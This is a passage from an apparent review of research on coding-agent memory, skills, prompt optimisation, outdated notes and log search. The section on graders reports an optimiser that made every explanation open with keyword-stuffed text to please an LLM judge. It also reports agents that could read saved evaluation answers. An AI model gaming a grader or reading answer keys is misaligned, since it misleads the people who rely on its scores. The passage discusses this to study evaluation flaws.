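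Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving out model-written files and limiting human-written ones to requirements that an agent couldn't learn from the project itself. Their tests may understate the value of those requirements, because the task descriptions in CtxBench are unusually detailed and a patch can pass the tests while breaking a project's conventions. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also cites an earlier study that found savings in time and tokens for Codex agents, but that study didn't control for how the file reached the agent.

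### Skills written by people and by agents

Skills are more specialised than project files. A skill is a folder that the agent opens when needed, with written instructions for one type of task and sometimes scripts or reference material. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, ran 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks with and without suitable skills. Human experts had chosen the skills, which had to contain general expertise and not the answers to particular tasks. With skills, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points.

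Li and colleagues also tested three of the combinations with skills that the agent wrote itself before starting. The last two columns give the change in percentage points from the run without skills.

| Agent | No skills | With expert-chosen skills | With self-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | +18.2 | −8.1 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | +19.7 | −11.3 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | +24.8 | −11.5 |

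Judging by the logs, the losses seem to have had several causes. Sometimes the agent never opened the skills it had written, sometimes writing them took effort away from the task, and some skills contained mistakes stated as fact. Nobody had tested these skills on practice tasks before the agents used them, so the result is a reason to be wary of untested instructions, but not of optimisers that score every draft.

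Expert-chosen skills helped most in fields that models probably know least about, with gains of 28.8 points in natural science, 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics. On one task, detecting intrusions into a computer network, the pass rate rose from zero to 81.5%. Short and medium-length skills raised the average by 19.0 and 21.5 points, but the most comprehensive ones raised it by only 0.7. Li and colleagues didn't assign lengths at random, so the longest skills may have been used on harder tasks. On 13 of the 87 tasks, skills lowered the pass rate, for example by prescribing an elaborate method where the agent's usual approach would have worked.

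The average gain is probably higher than a typical user would see. Li and colleagues rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) also points out that most evidence about skills comes from tests where someone has already picked the right one, whereas a working agent has to choose from everything installed. Scores from different papers may not be comparable, because the current version of Li and colleagues' benchmark shares only 79 of its 87 tasks with an earlier one, according to *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026).

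The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The helpful skills contained tested scripts, file formats and procedures that an agent would struggle to work out by itself, whereas many of the project files described code that the agent could read for itself.

### Overfitting and noise

Even when optimisation works, the validation score usually overstates the gain. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) examined 17 searches that changed the prompt. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the validation sets and 5.2 on the test sets. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the two gains were nearly equal (2.9 and 2.6 points), but on the other benchmarks they were 15.0 and 8.9.

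A prompt that keeps growing can be a warning sign. The optimiser in *SAGE* (2026) kept adding rules for telling similar financial terms apart until the prompt reached about 12,000 tokens, and that prompt did poorly on test data. On AppWorld, where the optimiser traced failures to a specific cause, it settled on a prompt of about 1,500 tokens. In Lumer and colleagues' main search, the two longest prompts also scored lower on validation than the shorter prompt they came from.

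The search also depends on chance. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) ran GEPA three times with Claude Opus 4.8, changing only the random seed. Two searches ended with a perfect validation score of 1.0 and the third with 0.55. A developer who ran only the third search might have decided that GEPA didn't work.

Some optimisers have rules against these problems. *MAS-PromptBench* (2026) keeps the starting prompt unless the new one scores higher on validation, although with 25 validation examples a worse prompt can still score higher by luck. *Simplicity is Enough* (2026) instructs its optimiser not to copy examples into the prompt. When a score drops slightly, the optimiser also has to check which examples changed between success and failure before it undoes the edit. If those examples differ from round to round without a pattern, the drop may be noise.

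### Graders that reward the wrong thing

More data doesn't help if the score is wrong. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an optimiser whose score came partly from a model that judged the agent's explanations. The judge gave higher scores to explanations with certain keywords, so the optimiser changed the prompt to make every explanation begin with a stock passage full of them. This raised the score without improving the explanations. In some early tests, agents could also read the saved results of previous evaluations, including the answers.

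A held-out test set would not expose the keyword trick if the same judge scored it, but an independent judge or a human reader might. Lumer and colleagues, for example, checked that their gain persisted with a judge from a different model family. Checking the judge on a small sample isn't enough, because the judge's prompt can overfit too. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 cases used to tune it, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54.

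### Moving a prompt to another model

An optimised prompt partly compensates for one model's weaknesses, which another model may not share. The evidence on whether prompts transfer between models is mixed. Agrawal and colleagues used the prompts that GEPA had found for Qwen3 8B unchanged with GPT-4.1 Mini. The average score rose by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts optimised on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), moving prompts between models lowered accuracy on a language-understanding test by an average of 1.4%. *APO-DD* (2026) found that some prompts that had helped Qwen3.5-9B made Gemma-4-12B perform worse than it did with the starting prompt.

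*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested 49 prompt transfers between models on chess puzzles. Accuracy rose in 31, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. A large gain on one model is a poor guide to how well a prompt will work on others. The prompt for Flash Lite produced the largest gain on its own model but made five others worse, while the prompt for Jev 1.13 helped all seven others.

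Developers face this problem whenever a provider retires a model. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes moving a question-answering system from Claude 3 Haiku to Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. With prompts that MIPROv2 had adapted for it, Nova made fewer errors on the first test set, mainly because it declined to answer more often. On a second test set, accuracy with these prompts fell. The prompt the developers had written for Claude worked about as well with Nova as any of the replacements.

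## How rewritten and outdated notes lower performance

Many note-taking agents revise their notes after every task without testing the new version, so a mistake can enter the notes and influence the next revision. An accurate note can also become false, for example if the database in the first section moves its current prices to a new column.

### One pass or a stream of updates

Zhang and colleagues tested what happens when a model keeps revising its lessons, in the same study as the AppWorld comparison of lessons with logs described in the section on measurement. They gave a model the same records on different schedules. In the one-pass schedule, the model read all the records together and wrote its lessons once. In the streamed schedule, the records arrived in small batches and the model revised its lessons after each batch, as a working agent would. An agent then attempted test tasks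 with all the lessons in its prompt.

On the household tasks of ALFWorld, agents scored 17 to 38 percentage points lower with streaming than with the one-pass schedule. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, the score rose until about step 20 and then fell until step 100, in some cases to below the score without memory. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, agents scored 0.64 with routines drawn from 8 examples but only 0.20 with routines drawn from 128, the same as with no memory.

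Notes that start out good can still become less useful as a model revises them. GPT-5.4 wrote ten lessons from 768 successful ALFWorld attempts, and the much smaller GPT-5-nano then revised them 200 times, reading six more attempts each time. Qwen3.5-27B completed 41 of 48 test tasks with the original lessons, 22 with the final version and 19 with none. Two smaller Qwen models each completed 35 tasks after 20 revisions but only 15 and 16 by the end, compared with 15 without lessons. In a similar run, GPT-5-nano merged 50 entries into one in a single revision, and the number of tasks Qwen3.5-27B completed fell from 37 to 24. A weak model made all these revisions, so it's unclear how much of the decline came from repeated revision and how much from the model's poor writing.

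### Puzzles that the model had already solved

Zhang and colleagues also built ARC-AGI Stream, a test made of coloured-grid puzzles in which they know exactly which puzzles belong together. Each puzzle combines one of six rules for choosing objects, such as "the largest object" or "objects inside a frame", with one of seven changes, such as recolouring them.

In one test, GPT-5.4 was given the correct solutions to 19 puzzles it had solved without memory. It went through them repeatedly, revising its lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds it solved only 10 of the 19 (52.6%). With lessons written in one pass, it solved 18.

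These numbers overstate the harm, because the researchers chose the puzzles for having a perfect score. When they repeated the experiment ten times, the agent averaged 70.0% with one-pass lessons and 55.8% with streamed ones, a gap of 14 points instead of 42. They also ran a larger set of 33 puzzles ten times:

| Notes | Average share solved | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
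| None | 58.5% | 33 |
| After one round | 55.1% | 22 |
| After ten rounds | 38.5% | 20 |

This set consists of the puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved at least half the time without memory. If the set included all of the original 19 puzzles and GPT-5.4 could solve them every time, its average without memory would have been at least 79%. The perfect score was therefore probably partly luck. The fall from 55.1% to 38.5% is better evidence, since both figures come from runs with notes and the selection favours neither.

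The last column shows a different kind of harm. After one round, the average was almost as high as without notes, but the agent never solved 11 of the puzzles and solved the other 22 about 83% of the time. The notes had made the agent more consistent, whether right or wrong.

### Agents in charge of their own notes

A fixed updating procedure might explain the lower performance, so Zhang and colleagues also let a coding agent, OpenCode, freely inspect, revise and delete its notes. Each model ran at its highest reasoning setting, and the table shows the share of 50 puzzles it solved.

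| Model | No memory | Best point | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models declined from their best score, but Claude Sonnet 5 still finished above its score without memory, contrary to the paper's caption. GPT-5.5 gained one puzzle and then lost six. Each best score is the highest of several noisy measurements, so later scores would tend to be lower even if the notes stayed equally good. That explanation is less convincing for GLM and DeepSeek, which each lost 11 puzzles.

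The same caution applies to a comparison of seven published memory systems, each of which fell below its peak score in at least one test. The drops varied greatly. On AppWorld, ACE lost 50 points with GPT-5.4-mini and 10 with Claude Sonnet 5.

### Which part of an update does the damage

A model can lose information when it first turns an example into a lesson. Old lessons can also mislead the model while it writes new ones, and rewriting an entry can damage its existing content. To separate these effects, Zhang and colleagues gave 400 puzzles to GPT-5.4 one at a time and restricted what it could see or change. They then tested it on 50 new puzzles of the same six kinds.

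| What the model does with its notes | New puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Keeps no notes | 38.6% |
| Rewrites existing entries | 43.2% |
| Only adds entries, and sees the earlier ones | 50.0% |
| Adds and deletes entries but never rewrites them | 64.0% |
| Only adds entries, and doesn't see the earlier ones | 70.0% |
| Keeps the solved examples themselves | 76.6% |

The table doesn't clearly support the paper's claim that rewriting is the most damaging step. Banning rewriting and deleting added 6.8 points, which is no more than the standard deviation between runs with rewriting. Hiding the earlier entries added another 20 points. At this pace of updating, old lessons seem to harm performance mainly by distorting new ones.

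With eight puzzles per update, hiding the earlier entries no longer helped. Because the model couldn't see its earlier entries, it accumulated nearly five times as many, and they eventually overflowed the context window. Letting the model delete entries helped by 14 points with one puzzle per update and by 10 with eight.

The remaining gap between 70.0% with the best lessons and 76.6% with the solved examples may come mostly from the program code in the examples. When the researchers stored the examples in ordinary language instead, the agent solved 70.4% of tasks, about the same as with the best lessons.

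### How a useful lesson becomes a bad one

To draw a lesson from several experiences, a model must first decide which ones belong together. Zhang and colleagues found that models often got this wrong when they had to write lessons at every step. In one run, the only entry left in the notes after ten passes over the 19 puzzles was an instruction to treat the largest object as a frame, erase it and everything outside it, and hollow out whatever was inside. A new puzzle required erasing every object of one colour. GPT-5.4 solved it on all ten test grids without notes. With the notes it solved none, because it mistook an object of that colour for a frame and returned an empty grid.

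The model could tell the six kinds of puzzle apart when it had more time. When it was free to keep examples, it stored some of every kind, but only after seeing 568 of them. Batches that mixed several types of task also produced worse notes than batches of one type.

Rewriting can also remove the conditions under which a lesson applies. In ALFWorld, a desk lamp matters only in tasks that require examining an object under a light, which made up 8 of the 48 test tasks. After GPT-5-nano had revised the notes 200 times, 21 of the 38 entries began with an instruction to always light the target with the lamp. More useful advice had disappeared, such as the tip that an agent can cool an object at the fridge without putting it inside.

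On WebShop, one routine told the agent to keep turning pages until a suitable product appeared, without defining "suitable". When the researchers deleted only this routine, GPT-5.4-mini made 14 perfect purchases out of 50 instead of 7, and GPT-5-mini made 23 instead of 18. Both models turned fewer than half as many pages. Each result is from a single run, but the drop in page-turning fits the explanation that the routine lowered performance by making the agent browse too long.

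Lessons can also be too narrow. When the puzzles all came from one family, the notes still worked on exact repeats but failed on simple variations. One ALFWorld entry contained an instruction to put a heated mug in the cabinet, although the destination in other tasks of the same type is a countertop or a shelf.

Failed attempts can mislead a model too. In a run that included them, two of the five final lessons described a type of puzzle that didn't exist, because the model mistook a recurring fragment of faulty code for a deliberate rule.

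Counting how often a lesson has helped doesn't stop it from becoming vague if its wording can change. ExpeL, a 2023 method, lets a model vote for lessons and edit them. One lesson began as specific advice about examining objects and ended as "Prioritize actions that directly advance the current subgoal", which would apply to any task. By then it had 99 votes, most of them for earlier versions.

Similar distortions affect facts about people. In an example from *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), a woman's plan to start an academy was stored as an academy she was already building. In the same study, replacing a correct note with a distorted one raised the failure rate of the model reading the notes by 84 to 93 percentage points, depending on the model. Removing a necessary note raised it by 93 to 99.5 points, so a distorted note was almost as bad as none. *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal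 Shape of User Facts* (2026) cites work by Kwon in which rewriting removed expressions of doubt and turned tentative reports into facts. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) warns that a rewritten note can keep the general topic but lose the names and dates that a later search would need.

Rewriting notes to consolidate them can work as intended, as *Use and Disuse* (2026) illustrates with one run in ALFWorld. Another desk-lamp lesson began as one specific operation and became more general as it was confirmed with different kinds of object, while details of individual episodes faded. The notes also held a mistaken impression from the agent's failure to find an apple and a potato. After the agent later found objects of both kinds, the notes were revised to attribute the earlier failures to the effort of searching.

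### Context length and a better prompt

Long prompts can lower performance on their own, so Zhang and colleagues tested whether length explained the decline. They padded the prompt with unsolved puzzles, lengthening it from about 99,000 to 790,000 tokens. GPT-5.5's score fell from 44.2% to 42.0% and GPT-5.4's from 28.2% to 24.6%, but neither change was statistically significant. With solved puzzles as padding, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 each lost about two points between 251,000 and 733,000 tokens.

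These tests provide little evidence about the effect of the first 99,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 solved 38.6% without memory in the experiment on updates, so that much padding may already have lowered its score by about ten points. A stronger argument against length as the cause is that agents did better with complete examples than with the shorter lessons drawn from them.

The researchers also used GEPA, the prompt optimiser from the previous section, to look for instructions that would help an agent with damaged notes. The best prompt raised accuracy from 47.9% to 66.3%, partly by instructing the model to distrust the notes: "Treat any provided strategy only as a tentative hint". It also instructed the model to work out the rule from the puzzle's own examples first. That is good advice even without notes, and Zhang and colleagues give no score for the new prompt without notes, so some of the gain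 may be unrelated to the damaged notes.

### Facts that change

A note can become wrong even if nobody rewrites it. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a series of tasks in which the correct way to use a tool eventually reversed. While the old method worked, an agent that kept every note did well. After the reversal, it succeeded in 21.0% of tasks, compared with 30.9% for an agent without memory. Results were nearly the same when the tasks involved real files.

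They also derive a condition for when an outdated note makes memory worse than useless:

```
ξ × η > b
```

Here ξ is the probability that the agent sees the outdated note, η is the probability that it then follows it, and *b* is the benefit of its other notes. If an agent sees a note about the old price column in 80% of tasks and follows it in half of those, the note causes errors in 40% of tasks. If the other notes raise the success rate by only 30 percentage points, the agent would do better with no memory.

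Their remedy, TEPA, files each note under a key, such as "column for electronics prices", with a value, such as `prc`. It counts how often later experience supports the value (*s*) or contradicts it (*f*), and estimates the probability that the note is still valid:

```
q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)
```

TEPA retires a note when *q* falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. A note with six confirmations has a *q* of 0.875, so this rule would retire it only after 16 contradictions in a row. TEPA therefore also retires a note when its recent success rate is below 0.34. If "recent" means the last three outcomes, two failures are enough. Retired notes go into an archive, where the agent no longer sees them but can recover them if the old value becomes correct again.

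With this method, the success rate after the reversal was 95.0%, compared with 79.6% for a simpler method that clears the memory after a failure. Zhou and colleagues ran these tests with fixed programs instead of a language model, and supplied keys that reliably identified conflicting notes. The 95.0% therefore measures how soon the rule reacts to a change, and a real agent might not follow an outdated note as faithfully as the program did. In the product-review database, for example, an agent could discover the outdated price column only from the score for its answer.

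Replacing the old value with the latest one did no better than keeping everything (21.0%), partly because the method was designed to save only successful experiences. After the reversal, it kept following the old note and failing, so it seldom found a new value to save.

Zhou and colleagues also used a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to answer questions about facts that change. The new facts were stated outright in the text, and simple replacement and TEPA both scored 89.0%, compared with 58.3% for keeping everything. But TEPA scored 4.0% on questions that required combining several facts, and zero on single-fact questions with the longest histories.

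In a further test, users' preferences changed. After they fully reversed, an agent that kept every note succeeded 13.8% of the time, while one without memory succeeded 83.7% of the time. A version of TEPA that tries out new notes before using them reached 87.2%. Trying out notes therefore prevented harm, but over the whole series it gave no measurable benefit over having no memory.

### Work that changes

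Advice can also fail when the agent's tasks change, even if the facts stay the same. In *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) had an agent running Gemini 3.6 Flash work through tasks in blocks, with 50 of one type followed by 50 of another. They compared ReasoningBank, which in this test retrieved only the most similar note, with GEPA and Meta-Harness, two optimisers from the previous section.

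In one series, the agent operates software for a user. The first block of requests lacks necessary details, so the agent has to ask for them. The requests in the next block are complete, and unnecessary questions lower the score. The table shows the percentage-point change from the agent's starting accuracy on new requests with missing details.

| Method | After the block with missing details | After the block of complete requests |
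|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | +12.5 | +4.5 |
| GEPA | +15.5 | +2.5 |
| Meta-Harness | +9.5 | +11.5 |

GEPA's prompt changed from advising the agent to ask for missing details to advising it to act at once. The share of attempts in which the agent asked rose to 29.8% after the first block, then fell to 11.2%. ReasoningBank kept its old notes but often retrieved the wrong ones. By the end, it retrieved a note from the other block for 52% of the requests with missing details. The two kinds of request have almost the same wording, so no similarity threshold could have separated them. Meta-Harness kept its gain because it tested every edit and rejected many, but it ended two points below its starting level on complete requests.

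New advice can also interfere with tasks the agent hasn't seen yet. In a longer series, GEPA's prompt after 100 database questions told the agent to explore the data before answering. On software requests with missing details, the agent then looked for the details itself instead of asking for them, and its accuracy was 6.8 points below its starting level. When the series moved on to software requests, GEPA compressed 3,386 characters of database advice into 1,034, and the gain on one database fell from four points to zero. In another series, with three very different environments, GEPA kept its earlier sections word for word and lost no performance.

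The next table shows averages across all four series in the study. The loss combines harm to tasks the agent hasn't reached yet with forgetting after a block ends.

| Method | Gain at the end of a task's own block | Loss during other blocks | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | +3.3 | 1.9 | +2.5 |
| GEPA | +6.2 | 4.3 | +3.7 |
| Meta-Harness | +2.2 | 2.1 | +1.4 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that methods trade lasting knowledge for faster learning. Their measure makes some of this trade-off inevitable, since a method that learns more has more to forget. It also counts every drop in performance as a loss but ignores rises, so random variation looks like forgetting. GEPA had the largest losses but also the highest final gain.

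Mixing the task types throughout the series didn't solve the problem. In the longer series, GEPA's final gain was 5.8 points with separate blocks but only 0.9 with mixed tasks. Advice for four kinds of work still had to fit in one prompt.

### Testing the remedies

Keeping the original evidence is the remedy with the most support. In four repetitions on ALFWorld, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini completed 51.6% of tasks without memory and 91.1% with the logs of earlier attempts. It completed 75.3% with ACE's lessons, 69.1% with Agent Workflow Memory and 57.1% with Dynamic Cheatsheet. A model had summarised each attempt in the logs separately, so the comparison is stronger evidence for keeping attempts apart than for keeping every word. On AppWorld, however, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 74% of tasks with ACE, 66% with the logs and 68% without memory.

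Evidence can disappear quickly from notes that an agent rewrites. *AMBER* (2026) examined web agents that overwrite their memory at each step. An error message was still in memory after two steps in 25.6% of attempts, and after five steps in 0.8%. These agents repeated a rejected action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 times for agents that only added to their memory.

A scaffold can let the agent revise its notes without losing the original evidence. The design in *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) stores the agent's history and images separately from its notes, so the agent can return to an image if its written description was wrong. This helps only if the agent decides to check. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) tested models that could follow links from their notes to the sources but could do only a limited amount of checking. They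 often relied on a restriction that a newer record had withdrawn. Rules for choosing which notes to check improved their decisions.

Consolidating less often also helps, though less than keeping examples. When GPT-5.4 had to consolidate its lessons after every puzzle, it solved 43.2% of the test puzzles at the end of the series. It solved 47.8% when it consolidated after every 8 puzzles, and 59.0% when it did so after every 32. Letting the model choose whether to consolidate at each of these intervals made no consistent difference, with scores of 49.0%, 39.8% and 55.4% respectively.

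New information should be saved promptly, even when notes are rewritten less often. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (2026) tested memory for long conversations and found that delaying writes lowered scores, because recent evidence was still scattered when a question arrived. Saving information immediately but merging only closely related topics worked better.

*Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) argues that an archive that only grows fills up with duplicates, outdated advice and contradictions, and that the scaffold should decide whether to add, merge, replace or reject each new note. Zhang and colleagues' finding that deletion helped in their experiment supports this, as do the results for TEPA.

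It is hard to tell which notes to retire. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) found that an outdated fact and its replacement are almost equally similar to a query, so similarity search does little to distinguish them. The paper proposes keeping a ledger of which fact replaced which.

*MoM* (2026) explains why this is harder for an agent than for an ordinary database. A database has fixed keys, but an agent must work out from the wording that "the price column" and "`prc`" refer to the same thing. The model may also mark the wrong note as outdated, and a later reader with limited space may never see the correction. MoM therefore keeps unresolved conflicts visible and lets the agent reopen an earlier decision. If a model overwrites the old note instead, it cannot undo a wrong update from its memory alone.

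## Keeping full records and searching them

An agent that writes notes or lessons has to guess what later tasks will need, a difficulty that Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) also describes. A scaffold can instead save every observation, action and result unchanged and give the agent ordinary tools for searching files. The agent then condenses the relevant parts only when it has a question.

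Some agents in the previous section did better with records than with lessons. Their records were in their prompts, which works only while the records fit. Search removes that limit, but the agent then has to find the right passage.

### One lookup, step by step

Suppose the agent in the database example has a log of all its queries, results and scores. Question 34 is about the average price of headphones. Electronics prices moved to the column `prc_v2` after question 20, but the agent doesn't know this.

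1. The agent runs `grep "price" log.txt`, which prints every line of the log containing that word. The results include several earlier questions about prices.
2. It opens one of them and sees that the price column is called `prc`.
3. It searches again, this time for `prc`, and gets these lines:

```
Q12  SELECT AVG(prc)/100 FROM g2_items ...   score 0.93
Q17  SELECT MAX(prc)/100 FROM g2_items ...   score 0.93
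Q23  SELECT AVG(prc)/100 FROM g2_items ...   score 0.00
```

4. The same kind of query worked twice and then failed. The agent reads the log around question 23, finds no error message, and suspects that the data have changed.
5. It uses one exploratory query to list the table's columns and another to compare `prc` with `prc_v2`. It then answers from the new column and scores 0.87.

With the log, nobody had to recognise at question 23 that the zero was worth writing down.

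### What writing, storing and reading cost

Writing lessons takes a lot of compute, because a model has to read every attempt, but using them takes little. Saving a log takes no model calls, but the agent has to search and interpret the log each time it uses it.

In *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) timed both approaches on ten conversations and 110 questions. Their system, RAW-RAG, is a basic form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant text and adds it to the prompt. RAW-RAG cuts the original conversation into overlapping passages of 256 tokens. It finds the 128 passages closest in meaning to each question, and a second model picks the best 15.

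RAW-RAG took 50 seconds to store the ten conversations and 256 seconds to search them for all the questions. Mem0, which uses a language model to extract facts, took 4,025 seconds to store them and 118 to search. Mem0 saved about 1.3 seconds of search time per question, so it would need roughly 3,200 questions about the same conversations to make up for the extra storage time. RAW-RAG took 20 minutes to store a single conversation of nearly a million tokens, while the five other systems that finished took between 3 and 27 hours.

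Reading takes more computation when the agent directs the search itself. *When Your Agent Opens the Chat App* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes ReFind, a system for searching chat logs that averages about 2.5 searches and five model calls per question. For a fact that the agent needs constantly, such as `g2` being the code for electronics, a one-line note takes less computation than 40 lookups.

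Storage costs little. A million tokens take up about 5 megabytes at five characters per token, the rate in Packer and colleagues' example. Privacy is a bigger concern, since a complete record keeps personal details that a summary might leave out.

### Full logs in unfamiliar games

*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested log search on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, whose rules the agent has to discover. The scaffold adds a log file and a prompt of about 30 lines to an ordinary coding agent, Codex or Claude Code. After each action, it records the action number, level, score, the agent's plan, the action and the resulting board. The agent can then search for every change in score to find the moves that completed a level. In one run, the agent wrote a script that replayed all the logged actions to test its model of the game.

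Each level is scored for efficiency by dividing the number of actions a person needs by the number the agent needs, then squaring the result, so an agent that needs twice as many actions as a person gets 25%. With a limit of 500 actions per game, the log raised the average score across three models by 18.0 percentage points. Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, 76.1%, and GPT-5.5 rose from 24.0% to 41.2%.

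The agent without the log could still save files, and it used 30% of its tool calls to write them. The experiment therefore compares a complete record with notes the agent chose to make, which is a harder test of the log than a comparison with no memory.

Specialised scaffolds for these games were about as good but used far more tokens. WorldModeler, Rodionov's scaffold with a prompt of about 600 lines, scored 45.1% with GPT-5.5 and used 5.8 times as many tokens as PRO-LONG, weighted by price. Schema, a scaffold for Claude models, scored 84.4% and PRO-LONG scored 82.1%, counting the better of two attempts at each game. Schema used 4.2 times as many tokens, but that figure counts only one attempt per game for each system, because Schema's developers published logs only for the attempts they kept. PRO-LONG's two attempts together still cost half as much as Schema's single attempt.

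Fox and colleagues also restricted what GPT-5.5 could do with the log:

| Tools available | Score |
|---|---|
| Reading files | 23.1% |
| Reading and `grep` | 27.2% |
| Reading, `grep` and Python | 38.3% |
| All of these, plus writing and editing files | 41.2% |

An agent that could only read the log did no better than one with a full set of tools and no log. Python made the largest difference, though some of that gain probably came from using it to plan moves, not just to search. Notes added little once the agent had the log. When the scaffold deleted the agent's other files after every call, the score fell by 0.5 points with the log and 4.1 without it.

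The log helped most when the current board didn't reveal how the game worked. In the game m0r0, GPT-5.5 scored 100% in all five runs with the log and averaged 34.2% without it. In sb26 and cd82, where the board shows most of what matters, scores were high with or without the log.

The experiments on ARC-AGI-3 test memory within one game. To test memory between attempts, Fox and colleagues had agents play the dungeon game NetHack five times in a row. The log made a modest difference in the first attempt. Over five attempts, GPT-5.6's best progress score averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it. For the open model Kimi, the averages were 11.3% and 5.1%. Every attempt started from the same random seed, so some of this advantage may come from knowing one particular dungeon.

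### Questions about old conversations

Most other evidence for searching raw records comes from questions about long conversations. In Letta's *Benchmarking AI Agent Memory* (2025), an agent running GPT-4o mini answered questions from LoCoMo, a benchmark of invented conversations, by searching files containing the conversations. It got 74.0% right. Mem0 had reported 68.5% for the best version of its own system.

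Letta sells an agent platform and was in a dispute with Mem0 over the results Mem0 had published for MemGPT, a system created by Letta's team. Letta's software also indexed the files for search by meaning, so they weren't entirely plain. A more basic problem is that LoCoMo conversations are short enough to fit in a prompt. Bao and colleagues list a score of 72.3% for GPT-4o mini with the whole conversation in context, so Letta's result is weak evidence about memory for histories too long to fit.

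In Bao and colleagues' own, broader comparison, RAW-RAG came first among the memory systems in six of seven combinations of benchmark and model. Its lead ranged from 0.13 points, which is less than one question out of 500, to 5.53 points. In the seventh, it lost to MemMachine, which also keeps the original conversation. Adding processing to RAW-RAG made it worse. On one benchmark, its score fell from 48.3% to 28.7% with extracted facts and to 42.5% with added summaries.

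To find out where information was lost, the researchers used the correct answers to select the most useful entries from each system's memory. Every system improved, but the model still did better with the original passages. RAW-RAG also fell about four points short in this test, so information lost when writing to memory can't explain the whole gap for the other systems.

ReFind searches by keyword and returns the messages around each match. It can limit a search to a range of dates, and it skips conversations the agent has already seen. With GPT-4o mini, it averaged 58.2% on six tests, compared with 53.2% for HippoRAG 2, which builds a graph of facts in advance, and 48.8% for a single keyword search. Li and colleagues took the other systems' scores from earlier work. With GPT-5-mini, limiting the agent to one search lowered its accuracy from 93.2% to 84.7% on 50 questions, and from 89.3%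 to 68.9% on 15 questions with longer histories.

The choice between keyword search and search by meaning is less clear. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) found that `grep` beat search by meaning in all ten combinations of model and harness when the results went straight into the context window. The test had 116 questions, and many of the answers appear word for word in the conversation. But one harness, used in five of the combinations, always began with 15 passages found by meaning, even in the `grep` condition.

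How the agent received the results mattered at least as much. GPT-5.4 in Codex scored 93.1% with `grep` when it saw the results directly and 55.2% when it had to open a file to see them. Scores also varied between experiments. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code scored 76.7% with `grep` in one experiment and 94.0% in another with the same questions and the full conversations.

### Log search against offline consolidation

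Some products also reorganise an agent's memory between sessions. A model rereads the logs, merges notes and corrects mistakes, which Anthropic calls dreaming. *The bitter lesson for agent memory* (Kumar, 2026) describes tests by the company Hatchery in which an agent could search its own event log or query it with SQL. Kumar reports that this log search matched or beat specialised systems on all the major memory benchmarks, and that stronger models gained more from it. He also reports that adding dreaming to log search gave no further benefit with strong models.

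Hatchery sells agent products, so it has an interest in the result. The finding about dreaming is also limited to strong models. The next section covers Anthropic's own comparison of organised notes with search. Kumar still recommends summaries, in several layers on top of a log that never changes, so that a developer can throw away a bad summary and build a new one from the original events.

### From recall to finished tasks

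Finding a fact in a conversation is easier than using it to make a decision. In a recall test, the agent can see from the question that it needs something from the past, and the question usually contains suitable search terms. During a task, the agent has to notice that it needs a fact, find it and act on it. Du reports that models with nearly perfect scores on LoCoMo dropped to between 40% and 60% on *MemoryArena* (2026), a benchmark whose later steps depend on what happened in earlier ones. MemoryArena's tasks are also harder in other ways, so memory may not account for the whole drop.

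In *Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Waseem, Shuvo and colleagues (2026) ran agents on 40 of MemoryArena's shopping tasks, each with six dependent steps. The agents completed 23.8% of the steps without memory, 31.6% with the memory system Mem0 and 31.1% with another, Hindsight. They almost never completed all six steps of a task. A third system, Acontext, retrieved the most records, but the agents' answers overlapped least with what it retrieved. The agents also saved their answers without learning whether they were right, so an early mistake could become a false memory. Waseem and colleagues didn't test search over a plain log.

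A developer whose company had built a product around searching old agent sessions reports that raw session records gave "zero performance benefit" on programming tasks when the agents had other sources of context (theahura, 2026, in *Agentics*). After months of testing, the developer suspected that access to the transcripts might even make agents worse.

This is probably because these agents already kept good records. They wrote detailed documentation and an explanation of every code change, and had instructions to read both before starting work. The transcripts mostly added abandoned ideas and details an agent had decided not to keep. In ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, the log was the only full account of what had happened.

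The post gives no task counts or scores, so it is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. It favours having people review proposed updates to agents' instructions, and the developer's company sells Nori, a set of agent tools that works this way. But the finding counts against the company's earlier product. The team accepts fewer than 20% of the updates its agents propose. The developer concludes that the rest would have made the agents worse, although a reviewer can also reject an update because it is unnecessary.

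### When search fails

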